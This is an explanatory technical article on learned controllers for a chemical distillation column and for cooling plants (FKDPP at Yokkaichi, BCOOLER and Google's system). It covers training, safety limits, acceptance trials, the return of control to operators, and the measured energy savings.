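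DPP provably converges to the policy that would be best without any penalty, so the penalty slows learning but doesn't change the final policy. If the best response to a low level is to open a valve wide and abruptly, DPP will eventually learn to do so.

### Kernels, and one choice per valve

A plant has too many possible states for an algorithm to store a separate preference for each. Kernel dynamic policy programming (KDPP) instead compares the current state with examples from training and gives the most similar ones the most weight. Takamitsu Matsubara's group at the Nara Institute developed it for robots with many joints, according to Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a consultant at Yokogawa, in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025). Trials on robots, like those on chemical plants, are slow and can break things.

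The kernel lets the algorithm learn from a small amount of data, but its estimates are good only near that data. If a column's level stayed between 45 and 55% throughout training, the examples would support a good estimate at 51% and a poor one at 80%. With a Gaussian kernel, a common choice, a state far from all the examples has almost no similarity to any of them, so the preferences also fall almost to zero and the policy barely favors one move over another. In such states, a limit outside the algorithm has to restrain the valves.

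The factorial part deals with the number of actions. If each valve has five possible moves, two valves have 25 combinations and ten valves have 9,765,625. An algorithm that treats the valves separately needs only 10 preferences for two valves and 50 for ten.

This saving makes it harder to coordinate the valves. Suppose the level is low and either of two valves should open, but not both. If the policy chooses for each valve independently and gives each an even chance of opening, both will open a quarter of the time, and neither will open another quarter. Training can still teach the policy to coordinate the valves, here by always opening the same one, but only if the training covers enough situations where coordination matters.

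The developers first combined the three parts in *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018). Vinyl acetate is a raw material for glues and paints, and simulated plants that make it are a common test for control methods. Omata, Ootakara and colleagues, including staff of Yokogawa and its subsidiary Omega Simulation, built a detailed simulation of such a plant. In its 2022 press release about Yokkaichi, Yokogawa wrote that an IEEE conference had recognised FKDPP as the first RL method usable for plant management. The company cited the developers' own conference paper for this, so the recognition seems to have been just the paper's acceptance.

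In *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020), Zhu, Cui and colleagues, including two Yokogawa researchers, went on to control a whole plant in a commercial simulator. Their algorithm, Factorial Fast-food Dynamic Policy Programming, replaces the exact kernel with a faster approximation. Without a prior model of the process, it learned a stable policy that increased the output of vinyl acetate and performed about as well as an advanced model-based controller. This is encouraging evidence about output, but a simulated plant can't show how operators would have responded to the controller's movements.

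### Thirty trials on a water rig

The experiment with the most published detail used a small but real rig on which Yokogawa trains engineers. *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control* (Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes how KDPP was connected to it. A pump lifts water to the top of three tanks, and the water runs down through the middle tank to the bottom one. The controller had to keep the bottom tank 30% full by adjusting one valve on the flow into the top tank. The delay between the valve and the bottom tank makes this difficult to do by hand. Because the rig has only one valve to control, the factorial part of the algorithm has nothing to split.

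Every two seconds, the controller read the three levels, two flows and the valve's position. It then changed the valve's opening by −3, −1, 0, +1 or +3 percentage points. The reward was

R = 0.1 × (30 − |L − 30|)

where L is the level in the bottom tank. It was 3 at the target, 2 at a level of 20 or 40%, and 0 when the tank was empty.

Each trial started with the bottom tank empty and lasted 200 decisions, or 400 seconds. The researchers updated the policy only between trials and stopped after 30 trials, which took about four hours. They repeated this training ten times for each of two versions of the controller. One version read its sensors once per decision, and the other read them four times, half a second apart, to capture how fast the levels were changing.

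| | Time to settle near the target | Average level afterwards (target 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| PID control | 208 s | 29.96% |
| KDPP, one reading per decision | did not settle reliably | 26.56 ± 11.95% |
| KDPP, four readings per decision | 82 s | 31.36 ± 1.49% |

With four readings, the learned controller settled in less than half the time PID took, though slightly further from the target. Takami and colleagues tuned the PID loop with the 1942 Ziegler–Nichols method, which tends to cause overshoot and did so here. More careful tuning might have narrowed the gap in speed.

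In the version with one reading, ten training runs with the same algorithm, penalty, valve steps and reward produced ten policies that behaved quite differently from one another. The penalty on change between updates did not make up for the missing information about the plant.

In its publicity, Yokogawa now usually gives 30 as the number of trials its algorithm needs to learn. In *Smart control, real impact*, Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), who work for Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, report stable control of simulated distillation and decantation within about 30 learning iterations. They contrast this with Deep Q-Networks, a well-known RL method that needs many more trials. Each trial is a long run, however. On the water rig, 30 trials contained 6,000 decisions.

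The evidence for such fast learning comes from experiments, because the theory guarantees much less. Azar and colleagues prove that after k rounds the loss in performance is at most

2γ × (4V_max + log(L)/η) / ((1 − γ)² × (k + 1))

where V_max is the largest possible return and L is the number of actions. With γ = 0.95 and k = 30, this comes to at least 98 times V_max. No policy can fall short of the best one by more than twice V_max, so the guarantee is empty at that point.

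The figure also leaves out the work of finding settings, such as η, that let the algorithm learn at all. In *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (2022), a follow-up from the same research partnership, Zhu, Takami and colleagues write that this trial and error takes up much of the set-up time in practice. They propose a more cautious update meant to ensure that each new policy is no worse than the last. On the simulated vinyl acetate plant, it learned useful policies under many settings, while the method they compared it with worked well only in a narrow range. Yokogawa also warns on a product page that training does not guarantee the best control model. According to Gopalakrishnan, a full project takes one to two years, and the one at Yokkaichi took 18 months from its start to the end of the field test.

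Quick training still helps operators indirectly, because engineers can discard a policy that behaves oddly and train another without losing months. But a short training run may include few examples of rare events, when operators most need to know what the controller will do.

### A smooth update can still open a valve fully

Researchers who use DPP say that it gives "smooth policy updates", a phrase that appears, for instance, in *Goal-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration for Robotic Cloth Manipulation* (2022). The phrase does not mean smooth valve movements, though a plant operator could easily read it that way. On the water rig, the trained policy with four readings started each run by opening the valve fully, and began to close it before the bottom tank reached 30%. Takami and colleagues explain that the reward was higher the longer the level stayed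 at 30%, so the controller learned to get there as fast as it could.

The KL penalty compares two versions of a policy in the same state, so it does not limit how far the valve moves from one action to the next. Suppose a policy opens the valve by 3 points whenever the level is below 30% and closes it by 3 points whenever the level is above. Once training has settled on this policy, later versions no longer differ from it and the penalty is zero, but the valve still reverses direction every time the level crosses the 30% target. A new policy could also differ greatly from the old one, and so incur a large penalty, while moving the valve by only one point at a time.

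On the rig, the list of permitted moves limited how fast a valve could open. A valve that starts closed and opens by at most 3 points every two seconds needs 34 decisions, or 68 seconds, to open fully. This limit is separate from DPP, so a greedy method with the same list would have been just as slow.

The reward could also have restrained the valve, but like BCOOLER's score, it had no term for movement. At the target, a controller that alternated between moving the valve +3 and −3 points would receive the same reward as one that held it still, as long as the tanks smoothed out the effect. Researchers have tested penalties for movement on other simulated plants. In this experiment and on its product page, Yokogawa measures success by how quickly the controlled quantity settles and how far it overshoots, so a controller can do well on both measures while moving its valve a lot.

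### What is public about the limits at Yokkaichi

Abrupt moves cause more trouble on the column than on the rig, because extra heat moves the level the wrong way at first and can harm purity. The 2022 press release, the article by Donepudi and colleagues, and Control Global's report of the ENEOS Materials talk describe the restraints on the controller only in general terms.

| | Water rig | Yokkaichi column |
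|---|---|---|
| What the controller moves | One valve | Two valves |
| Permitted moves | −3, −1, 0, +1 or +3 points | Not given |
| Time between decisions | 2 seconds | Not given |
| Reward | Formula published | Aims named, but no formula or weights |
| Bounds on the valve | None beyond the permitted moves | "Rule-based limits", without values |

The missing reward weights matter because the controller's aims conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that the reward subtracts 1 for each point the level is off target and w for each unit of steam used. The level has drifted by 2 points, and correcting it would take one unit of steam. With w = 1 the controller would correct the level, and with w = 3 it would let the level drift. An operator who sees the level drifting needs to know whether the engineers intended the drift.

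Control Global reports that "rule-based limits" constrained the AI while the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. These limits could be bounds on how far each valve opens, caps on each move, conditions on the level, or some combination. Gopalakrishnan was a little more specific to Chemical Processing, describing boundaries that the controller can't cross and a coded penalty that grows as the process moves away from the desired outcome. He doesn't distinguish between the two, but they protect the plant differently. A penalty teaches the controller to avoid a region during training, so a policy that has learned badly may still go there, whereas a hard bound works however badly the policy has learned.

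If the values were published, an outsider could work out how much time operators have to react. Suppose a valve normally sits at 40% and may open only as far as 50%, by at most 1 point a minute. A faulty controller would then need ten minutes to reach the bound. If the column's level was at 50% at that point and fell by half a point a minute with the valve at its bound, operators would have another 40 minutes before the level reached an alarm at 30%. Without the bound, the level could fall much faster. The engineers at Yokkaichi presumably made a similar calculation, since JSR's part in the project included judging the system's safety and planning safeguards.

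When the controller reaches a limit, the control system might hold the valve there, ignore the request, or return control to the operators. A controller trained in a simulator without these limits might keep trying to move the valve past them, because it never learned that the valve could stop responding. Engineers can avoid this by putting the same limits into the simulator, but the companies don't say whether they did.

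Yokogawa's own staff differ on a more basic point, whether the controller adjusts setpoints or moves the valves directly. Donepudi and colleagues credit it with "setpoint adjustments", and Gopalakrishnan also speaks of setpoints. If it did adjust setpoints, a PID loop would soften its moves. The press release and the manager at ENEOS Materials, both sources closer to the project, describe direct control of the valves. The press release also lists entering setpoints as a separate use of AI, for parts of a plant that already have automatic control.

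Regulators may have received a fuller description. FDMA (2021), a document from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency, summarises reliability assessments for seven industrial AI projects, including an "Optimization of Operation" case by Yokogawa and JSR that is probably the Yokkaichi project. The summaries cover each system's structure, its relationship to other systems and the qualities its developers aimed for. They date from March 2021, ten months before the controller took over the valves, so the final limits may have been different.

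### "Explainable operation"

In the press release, Yokogawa lists "Explainable operation" among the benefits of FKDPP but does not define it. The phrase could mean that the algorithm shows why it chose a move, or that engineers who look at a move can find a reason for it in the plant's process.

The published evidence supports only the weaker claim that engineers could find reasons for the policy's behaviour. They used past operating data to check how the policy would have acted when problems occurred. If they found its behaviour hard to explain, they sent it back for more training, according to Control Global. Someone had therefore managed to explain the behaviour that reached the plant. Engineers could screen any controller this way, including a neural network, so this screening tells us little about FKDPP in particular.

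The screening helps operators, but it can reject good moves. For example, a team that had missed the sensor error behind BCOOLER's 47°F setpoint would have sent that policy back. Engineers may also think of a plausible reason for a mistaken move. The companies have not said how many policies they sent back or given an example of a puzzling move and its explanation, so it is hard to judge how strict the screening was.

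Some features of the algorithm could support the stronger claim. The controller has a preference for each of a short list of moves per valve, so a screen could show how much higher the preference for +1 is than the preference for no change. With an exact kernel, engineers could also trace a preference back to the training examples that contributed most to it. The Fast-food approximation would make that harder because it doesn't compare the state with individual examples. None of the accounts describes operators at Yokkaichi seeing either kind of information.

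The training service for Yokogawa's smaller industrial controllers displays each trained control model as a graph for review, which is the closest thing to an explanation in the company's products. The service's simulator handles one input and one output, so a single curve can show which way the valve will move at every level. A distillation column with two valves, changing weather and several competing aims would need many such graphs, and an operator on shift could not take them in at a glance.

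Operators at Yokkaichi may get more help from the policy's stability over time. Donepudi and colleagues write that the model resumed work after a routine shutdown without retraining. They describe training it in a simulator and then installing the result, although they also compare it to an engineer who is "constantly learning". If the policy does stay fixed, and always takes its preferred action instead of drawing one at random, the same readings will produce the same response next month as today. Operators could then learn how it responds by watching it, which BCOOLER's daily retraining and deliberate exploration made difficult.

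## Acceptance checks and the return of control to people

Operators can learn how a controller behaves only after it is allowed to run, and a plant's owner needs reasons to allow that. At Yokkaichi, people evaluated the controller's instructions for months and entered them by hand before it moved a valve itself. DeepMind tested whether BCOOLER's networks reflected experts' understanding of cause and effect. Google's operators carried out an earlier system's recommendations themselves, found that this took too much effort, and asked for more automation.

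An acceptance check can test whether a controller agrees with experts, keeps the plant safe, or behaves in ways operators can roughly predict. A controller may meet one of these criteria but not another. For example, experts may approve of a move they would never have predicted. The published checks mostly test agreement and safety.

### Six months of entering the settings by hand

In its 2022 press release, Yokogawa describes the checks that it and JSR made before closed-loop control. After training the controller on a simulator, they ran it on past operating data to see whether it was stable and how it acted when problems had occurred. They then gave it live data and checked whether it was still stable, the product met its specification, and veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions.

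Past data can test a controller's decisions only one at a time. Suppose the records show that an operator opened a valve on a column by 2 points at 10:00. Engineers can feed the 10:00 readings to the controller and find that it would have opened the valve by 1 point. But the 10:15 readings reflect the operator's move, so the records can't show how the column would have behaved over a whole morning under the controller, or whether the product would have stayed pure enough.

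The human-in-the-loop trial filled this gap because the plant responded to the recommendations that operators accepted. The trial lasted six months, according to Control Global. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the long review helped operators understand and trust the model. Reviewing the recommendations probably added little to their work, since they were already adjusting the two valves about every 15 minutes. At that rate, six months of continuous operation would have given them about 17,000 chances to compare the controller's recommendations with their own decisions.

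The trial also did not show how the column would have responded to any recommendations that operators rejected. Those were probably the strangest ones, and under closed-loop control such moves go straight to the valves. The companies have not published the number of rejections, which would be the most direct measure of how far the controller and the operators agreed.

An operator's satisfaction with the recommendations also does not show that the operator could have predicted them, because it is easier to judge a recommendation on the screen than to say beforehand what it will be. The trial could have tested prediction with little effort if operators had written down the range they expected for each setting before looking. None of the accounts mentions such a record, and operators still telephoned a colleague during the 35 days of closed-loop control to ask whether they could stop the AI.

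The engineers sent the model back to training when its energy benefit was unclear or its behaviour was hard to explain. The energy benefit matters to operators too, because they have no reason to put up with a controller that behaves unfamiliarly and saves no energy.

Yokogawa and JSR also worked on acceptance directly. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which subsidised the project, interviewed them for *スマート保安事例集*, its fiscal 2020 collection of "smart safety" case studies. The companies described workshops for everyone involved to explain how the work would become easier. They warned that new technology can burden site staff for a while, and that both sides have to be convinced, especially in companies where site staff have a strong voice. They dealt one by one with worries such as whether the new way of working would affect product quality. These conversations may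 have made operators more willing to take part in the trial, but they could not reveal a fault in the policy.

The controller that took over in April 2022 was a revised version of the one that had passed the 35-day test. Yokogawa used data on how the earlier version had behaved to make the new one more stable, and installed it after a maintenance shutdown. The field test had ended on 21 February, so at most ten weeks passed before the new version started, and the plant was shut for part of that time. The accounts do not say which checks the team repeated, though a revised version of a proven controller may well need less review. Operators who had learned how the old version behaved would have had to notice what had changed. The new version ran for almost a year before formal adoption, which served as a further trial.

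### Japan's guidelines and the published case

The project could draw on government guidelines for AI reliability, prepared for METI by a committee that included Keiichiro Kobuchi of Yokogawa Digital and Masataka Masutani, a general manager at JSR. The first edition appeared in November 2020, three months after the Yokkaichi project began, according to the health and labour ministry's notice of the revision, *プラント保安分野AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改訂*. The second edition is the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021).

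The guidelines include complaints from industry that explain why the ministries thought guidelines were necessary. One plant owner would entrust only non-critical equipment to AI because nobody had assessed the AI's reliability well enough, and added that such equipment might not need maintaining anyway. A vendor found it hard to make customers understand how reliable its AI was.

An assessment under the guidelines starts from what the whole system must achieve, called quality in use. The developers then decide what the learned component must deliver. They set one level for avoiding risk (0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1) and another for performance (0, 1 or 2), and these levels determine how strict the requirements on data, model and operation are. In a worked example, an early-warning system for faults has a risk level of 0.1 and a performance level of 1, which lead to the lowest of three grades of internal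 requirements. Its developers must sample normal operation thoroughly but need not cover abnormal operation. The revision also explained how this assessment relates to established methods of risk analysis such as HAZOP, in which engineers ask what would happen if each flow or temperature in a plant departed from its intended value.

The same council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) contains the case by Yokogawa and JSR that probably describes the Yokkaichi column. METI's collection makes this almost certain, since it lists the two companies' project of the same year as an AI control system for a butadiene plant. The developers tested the controller on a year of data from the real equipment. The case sets these requirements:

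| Aim for the whole system | Requirement on the learned controller |
|---|---|
| Never cause conditions beyond the equipment's safe operating specifications | Keep outputs within a range that matches those specifications |
| Give stable output under various conditions | Keep the prediction accuracy of operating parameters at or above a certain level |
| Use energy more efficiently than before | Recommend values that keep efficiency indicators above a certain level |

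The requirement on stable output comes closest to predictability, but the summary does not define "accuracy" for a controller that chooses settings. If the developers measured accuracy against the year of plant data, a controller would score higher by matching the operators' past choices. That would conflict with the third requirement, since a controller can save energy only by departing from those choices.

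The published case also covers only a reference system, in which the operator judges each recommendation and decides whether to use it, and not the final system. The 2022 press release describes the companies' own checks for closed-loop control but does not mention the guidelines, so it is unclear whether anyone repeated the assessment for that step. The people who did the work also had inside knowledge of the guidelines, which should have made them careful but not independent assessors.

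The summary also covers a system that controls a plant directly, which the AI company Preferred Networks worked on with ENEOS Corporation, an oil refiner in the group that later took over the Yokkaichi business. The system must show operators whether the plant is within the range covered by its training, and its developers must limit how often it wrongly reports that the plant is within that range. The case for the Yokkaichi column has no such requirement. This kind of warning would help operators there, because they can't tell from the valve positions how far the plant is from the kernel's training examples.

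### Testing BCOOLER's predictions against expert knowledge

BCOOLER's developers put most of their effort into checking its networks before deployment, because a long trial with people entering the settings would not have suited it. The facility manager expected it to match the SOO within a few weeks. People would also have had to enter twelve settings every five minutes, or 3,456 a day, compared with 192 a day for setting two valves every 15 minutes.

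The team began with relationships that experts were sure of, such as that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy. They then estimated the size of each effect from the plant's records, comparing only periods with similar conditions. For the number of chillers, for example, they used data from times when the wet-bulb temperature was between 55 and 60°F. They turned a few dozen of these relationships into unit tests, the software engineering term for small automatic checks that each cover one thing. Each test takes a recorded moment, changes one action, holds everything else fixed, and compares the predicted effect with the expected one.

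One test that Luo and colleagues describe takes a moment when the chillers' temperature setpoint was 42°F and has the networks predict how energy use would change at 41.5°F and at 42.5°F. A chiller works harder to make colder water, so the predicted energy use should rise at the lower setpoint and fall at the higher one. The table uses invented figures to show how three models might do.

| | Change in energy use at 41.5°F | Change in energy use at 42.5°F | Average error (percentage points) |
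|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | +0.75% | −0.75% | |
| Model that has learned the effect | +0.6% | −0.7% | 0.10 |
| Model that ignores the setpoint | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Model that has learned it backwards | −0.75% | +0.75% | 1.50 |

An ordinary measure of prediction error would hardly distinguish these models. If the plant draws 300 kW, an effect of 0.75% is about 2 kW, and changes in the weather and the building's load can alter the plant's power use by far more than that. But BCOOLER chooses between actions by comparing differences this small. The early networks had low prediction errors even though their predictions did not depend on the actions, and the developers found this fault only when they tested how the predictions responded to each action. They later accepted somewhat higher prediction errors to get better results on the unit tests. The tests also showed that the networks had still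 not learned how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, although these pumps draw a lot of power.

The number of tests soon became too large to inspect by hand, so the developers combined them into one score:

score = average over relationships of (average over data points of |predicted change − expected change| ÷ scale)

The scale makes errors in different units comparable. For most relationships, it was the standard deviation of the measured trend. For energy use, the developers chose a constant by hand because most of the variation came from the weather. Lower is better, and the score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. The paper doesn't make clear whether the networks retrained each day also had to pass this check, or only models with a changed design.

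An average can hide one serious mistake. Suppose two models are scored by their average error on 30 relationships. The first has an error of 0.1 on 29 of them but has learned the other backwards, with an error of 1.5, so it scores 0.15. The second has an error of 0.2 on all 30 and scores 0.20. The first model gets the better score, though it might predict that running an extra pump saves power, and an optimiser would act on that prediction whenever it could. A rule that rejected any model with the wrong sign on an important relationship would have caught this, and the developers may have applied one informally.

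The tests measure whether the networks agree with experts about what each action does. They also contribute to safety, because BCOOLER's filter uses the same networks to predict temperatures. But each test changes a single action, while BCOOLER can change several at once. Warmer chilled water and a lower pump flow might each be acceptable alone but together leave the building too warm. The tests also check only the networks' predictions, not BCOOLER's decisions, so a building operator who saw a perfect score would still not know what BCOOLER was about to do.

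Once BCOOLER was running, its developers regularly compared its decisions with the SOO's to check that it was working properly. Several times they found that the SOO had taken actions that BCOOLER would also have taken if its limits had allowed them, so they worked with Trane to relax those limits. A check for odd behaviour would miss limits that are stricter than the plant's own practice.

### From recommendations to direct control at Google

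Google's move to direct control in 2018 grew out of its operators' experience with the 2016 recommendation system. According to Gamble and Gao, the operators told the developers that they had learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment instead of less, but that following its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The operators asked whether they could get similar savings without carrying out the recommendations by hand.

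The years of recommendations were partly like the trial at Yokkaichi, since operators could see what the system recommended and what happened when they complied. However, Google does not describe them as an acceptance test and gives no figures for how often operators declined. The complaint was about workload, so it does not show that the operators could foresee the system's choices or trusted it completely. The account also comes from the developers, who had reason to welcome a request for more automation.

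When Google moved to direct control, people no longer reviewed each action. Google instead had the system check its actions against a list of safety constraints that the operators defined in advance. This takes much less of the operators' attention than judging each action, but they may have no occasion to ask about a strange action that stays within the constraints.

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms that were meant to keep the 2018 system behaving as intended:

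| Mechanism | When it acts |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation, which removes low-confidence actions | Before an action reaches the plant |
| Two-layer verification, by the AI system and again by the local control system | Before an action reaches the plant |
| Constant communication between the cloud-based AI and the plant | During operation |
| Continuous monitoring for breaches of the safety constraints | During operation |
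| Automatic failover to a neutral state after a breach | When control changes hands |
| Smooth transfer during failovers, to prevent sudden changes | When control changes hands |
| Rules and heuristics as a backup | When control changes hands |
| Human override, which takes precedence over any AI action | At any time |

Most of these mechanisms take effect after something has gone wrong. That is sensible for a data centre, where a cooling failure could stop the servers, but it tells operators little about normal running. None of the eight explains an action to the operator. The description is also too general for an outsider to judge how well the mechanisms work. For example, it does not define the neutral state or specify how long the plant would wait after losing the connection before switching to the local rules.

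Google also planned to expand the system's operating range as the technology matured. Widening the range in steps lets people gain experience with small movements before they see large ones. Operators also have to update their expectations each time, because a setting that was previously out of bounds may now be normal.

### How control returns to people

All three deployments let people stop the controller, but they differ in what happens automatically and in what takes over.

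| | Google, 2018 | Trane sites | Yokkaichi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop it | Operators | Trane or the developers | Operators |
| What stops it automatically | A breach of a safety constraint | A breach beyond a tolerated amount, or a failure to produce any action | Not given |
| What takes over | On-site rules | The SOO | Ordinary DCS operation |
| How the handover works | Smooth transfer | Not given | Not given |
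| How it resumes | Not given | Trane turns it on again by hand | Not given |

The arrangement at the Trane sites is the most fully described. The SOO ran the plant by default, and the plant ignored BCOOLER's settings until an operator of the building management system flipped a switch to accept them. Either Trane or the developers could turn BCOOLER off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, but Trane then had to flip the switch again to bring it back. This requirement is useful because a controller that could reconnect itself might repeatedly drop out and return, disturbing the plant with each change.

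The system could remove BCOOLER automatically even when the plant was not in trouble, because a software bug or conflicting constraints could stop BCOOLER from producing an action. The developers sometimes learned of a data problem only when they saw that the system had removed BCOOLER. BCOOLER filled short gaps in sensor readings with recent values, which would have prevented some needless removals. Operators on shift would have seen only that the SOO was controlling the plant again, and would have needed to be told why.

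A handover is more difficult after a breach. BCOOLER could exceed a constraint by a tolerated amount before it lost control, so the SOO would take over a plant that was already outside its limits. The settings could also change sharply. In an invented example, if BCOOLER had set the condenser water to 68°F and the SOO's fixed value was 75°F, the setpoint would jump by 7°F at once. Moving it 1°F every five minutes would take 35 minutes, but a slow transfer leaves some of the rejected controller's settings in place for longer. Google does not say how gradual its own transfer is.

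The trial design gave staff at the Trane sites regular practice with handovers. BCOOLER and the SOO alternated daily, so the plant changed controllers about 90 times in three months. The staff saw many more ordinary handovers than most operators of an automatic system ever do, though an emergency handover would still be less familiar.

At Yokkaichi, operators could stop the AI, and the existing alarms and interlocks backed them up. Sakura's principle was that the model was "never the only safety barrier". The companies also planned how staff should respond if the AI malfunctioned, but they have not published the plan. An interlock may protect the plant by stopping the operation, so being able to step in earlier matters for production as well as safety.

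Stopping the controller there makes more work for operators than it does at the cooling plants, because no set of rules is ready to take over and they have to move the two valves by hand again. They might also take over at an awkward point. If the controller has just added heat to bring down a high level, the level rises for a while before it falls, and an operator who takes over during the rise may not know whether the last move was a mistake or has not worked yet. A display of the controller's recent moves and its target would help, and the DCS may well provide one.

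Staff can also go back to an earlier version of the controller. They told Yokogawa that they were building a new model and would return to the current one if it did not work. Going back keeps the valves under automatic control, and operators already know how the restored version behaves.

People can take back manual control only if they still know how to run the process by hand. Yokogawa says that relieving experienced operators of controlling the valves around the clock improves safety, because it reduces their burden and prevents errors. It also gives them less practice. In METI's case collection, Kansai Electric Power says that accident response at its power stations still relies on veterans, and that it fears skills will decline as routine work is automated. It has added notes on the know-how behind each task to its new work manuals. The accounts of Yokkaichi do not mention such notes,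 or any drills in running the two valves by hand.

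## Live tests of learned cooling control against existing rules

People who let a learned controller run a cooling plant accept some odd behaviour because they expect it to use less energy. The two Trane tests are the best published evidence that BCOOLER did so, because BCOOLER and the SOO ran the same plants in the same months. Tests elsewhere made weaker comparisons, though some describe the limits on the controller's movements more fully. None of them ran the same controller with and without a cap on how far it could move.

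### Matching the hours at the Trane sites

BCOOLER controlled two cooling plants, one serving several buildings on a university campus and the other a commercial building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, it alternated daily with the SOO for three months. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on each day of the week once a fortnight, so neither ran on all the quiet Sundays.

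Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each handover to keep one controller's actions from affecting the other's results. With 90 daily handovers, this would remove 180 of 2,160 hours and leave each controller about 990. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, and compared the two controllers only within each group. The table uses invented figures to show why this matters.

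| Conditions | SOO | BCOOLER | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool weather, low load | 200 kW for 40 hours | 160 kW for 60 hours | 20% |
| Hot weather, high load | 600 kW for 60 hours | 576 kW for 40 hours | 4% |

Over all hours, the SOO draws 440 kW on average and BCOOLER 326 kW, an apparent saving of 26%. Most of that difference arises because BCOOLER ran more often in cool weather. In similar weather, BCOOLER saves 40 kW in cool hours and 24 kW in hot ones. There were 100 cool hours and 100 hot hours in total, so the average saving is 32 kW, or 8% of the SOO's weather-matched average of 400 kW.

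Averaging the two percentages instead would give 12%, because a large saving on a small amount of power would count as much as a small saving on a large amount. Luo and colleagues write that they averaged the difference in performance, weighted by the time spent in each group. That could describe either calculation. The choice of calculation could have affected their results, since BCOOLER did best when the load was low.

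Dropping the hours after a handover makes the energy comparison fairer, but an abrupt change of settings would show up in those same hours. The published savings therefore do not measure the effects of switching between controllers.

### Savings of 9% and 13%

BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the SOO at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* assigns the 9% to the university and the 13% to the commercial building, which matches the order in which Luo and colleagues describe the sites. The figures cover the chiller plant but not the fans that blow air through the buildings. Warmer chilled water can make those fans use more energy, so the saving for a whole building may be smaller.

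The SOO was a fairly strong baseline because engineers had tuned Trane's rules before the tests, when they overhauled the plants to prepare them for AI control. Luo and colleagues infer that BCOOLER would save more at an average plant, which is plausible but untested. Better rules might have narrowed the gap further. At one site the SOO kept the condenser-water setpoint constant, and a written rule that moved it with the wet-bulb temperature could have achieved part of BCOOLER's gain there.

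BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and at high loads, although it still beat the SOO. Luo and colleagues suggest that equipment running close to its maximum leaves the controller few choices. If the building needs every chiller at nearly full power, shifting work between chillers and towers cannot save much. In mild weather, the controller can meet the same load in many ways, some of which use less energy than others.

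The season therefore matters, and the published breakdown by temperature and load runs only from 19 July to 1 November 2021, from midsummer into autumn. A full year would add winter, when free cooling may leave less to save, and early summer, when the plant uses a lot of energy and BCOOLER has less room to improve on the rules. The developers argue that the range of weather in the tests makes the results more likely to hold all year. The survey more cautiously describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, durable rollout.

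BCOOLER's cumulative saving rose during the test. Luo and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the networks had more data, the team fixed software faults, and autumn weather left more room for savings. The team also relaxed some of BCOOLER's limits after finding them too tight, which could have contributed. The software that passed BCOOLER's actions to the equipment changed several times. The 9% and 13% savings therefore come from a series of versions that engineers kept improving, and a controller without that continued work might save less.

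Luo and colleagues give each saving as a single figure, without a margin of error. The roughly 990 hours per controller overstate the evidence, because hours in the same day share a controller and similar weather. The effective sample is closer to 45 days per controller. Weather alone is unlikely to explain a saving found at both sites, but it could easily explain the difference between 9% and 13%.

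### Breaches of the limits under both controllers

A controller can save energy by letting a building get too warm, so the savings are hard to judge without knowing how well it kept to the limits. Luo and colleagues compared how often BCOOLER and the SOO satisfied each observation constraint at one of the two sites. BCOOLER satisfied the constraints most of the time, about as often as the SOO did. They infer from this that occupants were as comfortable as before, but they do not report asking the occupants.

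A comparable breach rate is a reasonable standard for a new controller, since operators had already accepted the SOO's behaviour. It is weaker evidence of safety, because the developers, Trane and the facility managers wrote these constraints for BCOOLER, and the SOO had never had to satisfy them. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, so some breaches were due to the limits themselves, which the team later loosened.

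The rate also leaves out the size of a breach. Supply water that is 0.2°F too warm for an hour would count for twelve times as much as water that is 4°F too warm for five minutes, though the second would worry an operator more. BCOOLER's worst breaches probably ended early, because the system returned control to the SOO when a breach exceeded a tolerated amount. Luo and colleagues do not explain whether the hours that followed counted towards BCOOLER's results, the SOO's or neither. If BCOOLER often had to return control in difficult conditions, the way those hours were counted could change both the savings and the rate of breaches.

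### Limits that barred useful actions

The tests compared BCOOLER, with all its limits, to the SOO, so they cannot show how much any one limit reduced its performance. Adding a version of BCOOLER without one of the limits would have split the three months among three controllers, leaving each about 30 days, and testing ten limits this way would have taken years.

The best live evidence of how limits affect savings comes from times when conflicting limits left BCOOLER with no permitted action. The SOO, the existing rule-based controller, then took over, and BCOOLER saved nothing until it regained control. If BCOOLER normally saved 10% of energy, for example, and the SOO ran for a tenth of BCOOLER's hours, the saving would fall to 9%.

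The developers found other cases by comparing the two controllers' decisions. BCOOLER's limits had barred some actions that the SOO took and that BCOOLER would otherwise have chosen, so it took actions it rated worse. The SOO's use of the barred actions suggests that the plant could tolerate them.

These cases show which limits prevented which actions, which the overall savings cannot show. They don't show the size of the loss, because Luo and colleagues do not publish how often the limits barred such actions or how much energy was at stake. The loss is also a prediction by BCOOLER's networks, which may have been wrong about some of the barred actions, in which case the limit saved energy.

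The comparison would also have missed many limits that were too tight. It could show that BCOOLER's limits ruled out a good action only if the SOO took that action, and the SOO kept many settings constant.

The errors are understandable. A facility manager can judge whether a situation is acceptable, but had never needed to list every unacceptable situation in advance as a set of inequalities. People who write such a list tend to include a margin, and the margins add up. Adding a limit also does no visible harm that day, whereas omitting one may damage a chiller.

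### Google's rise from 12% to 30%

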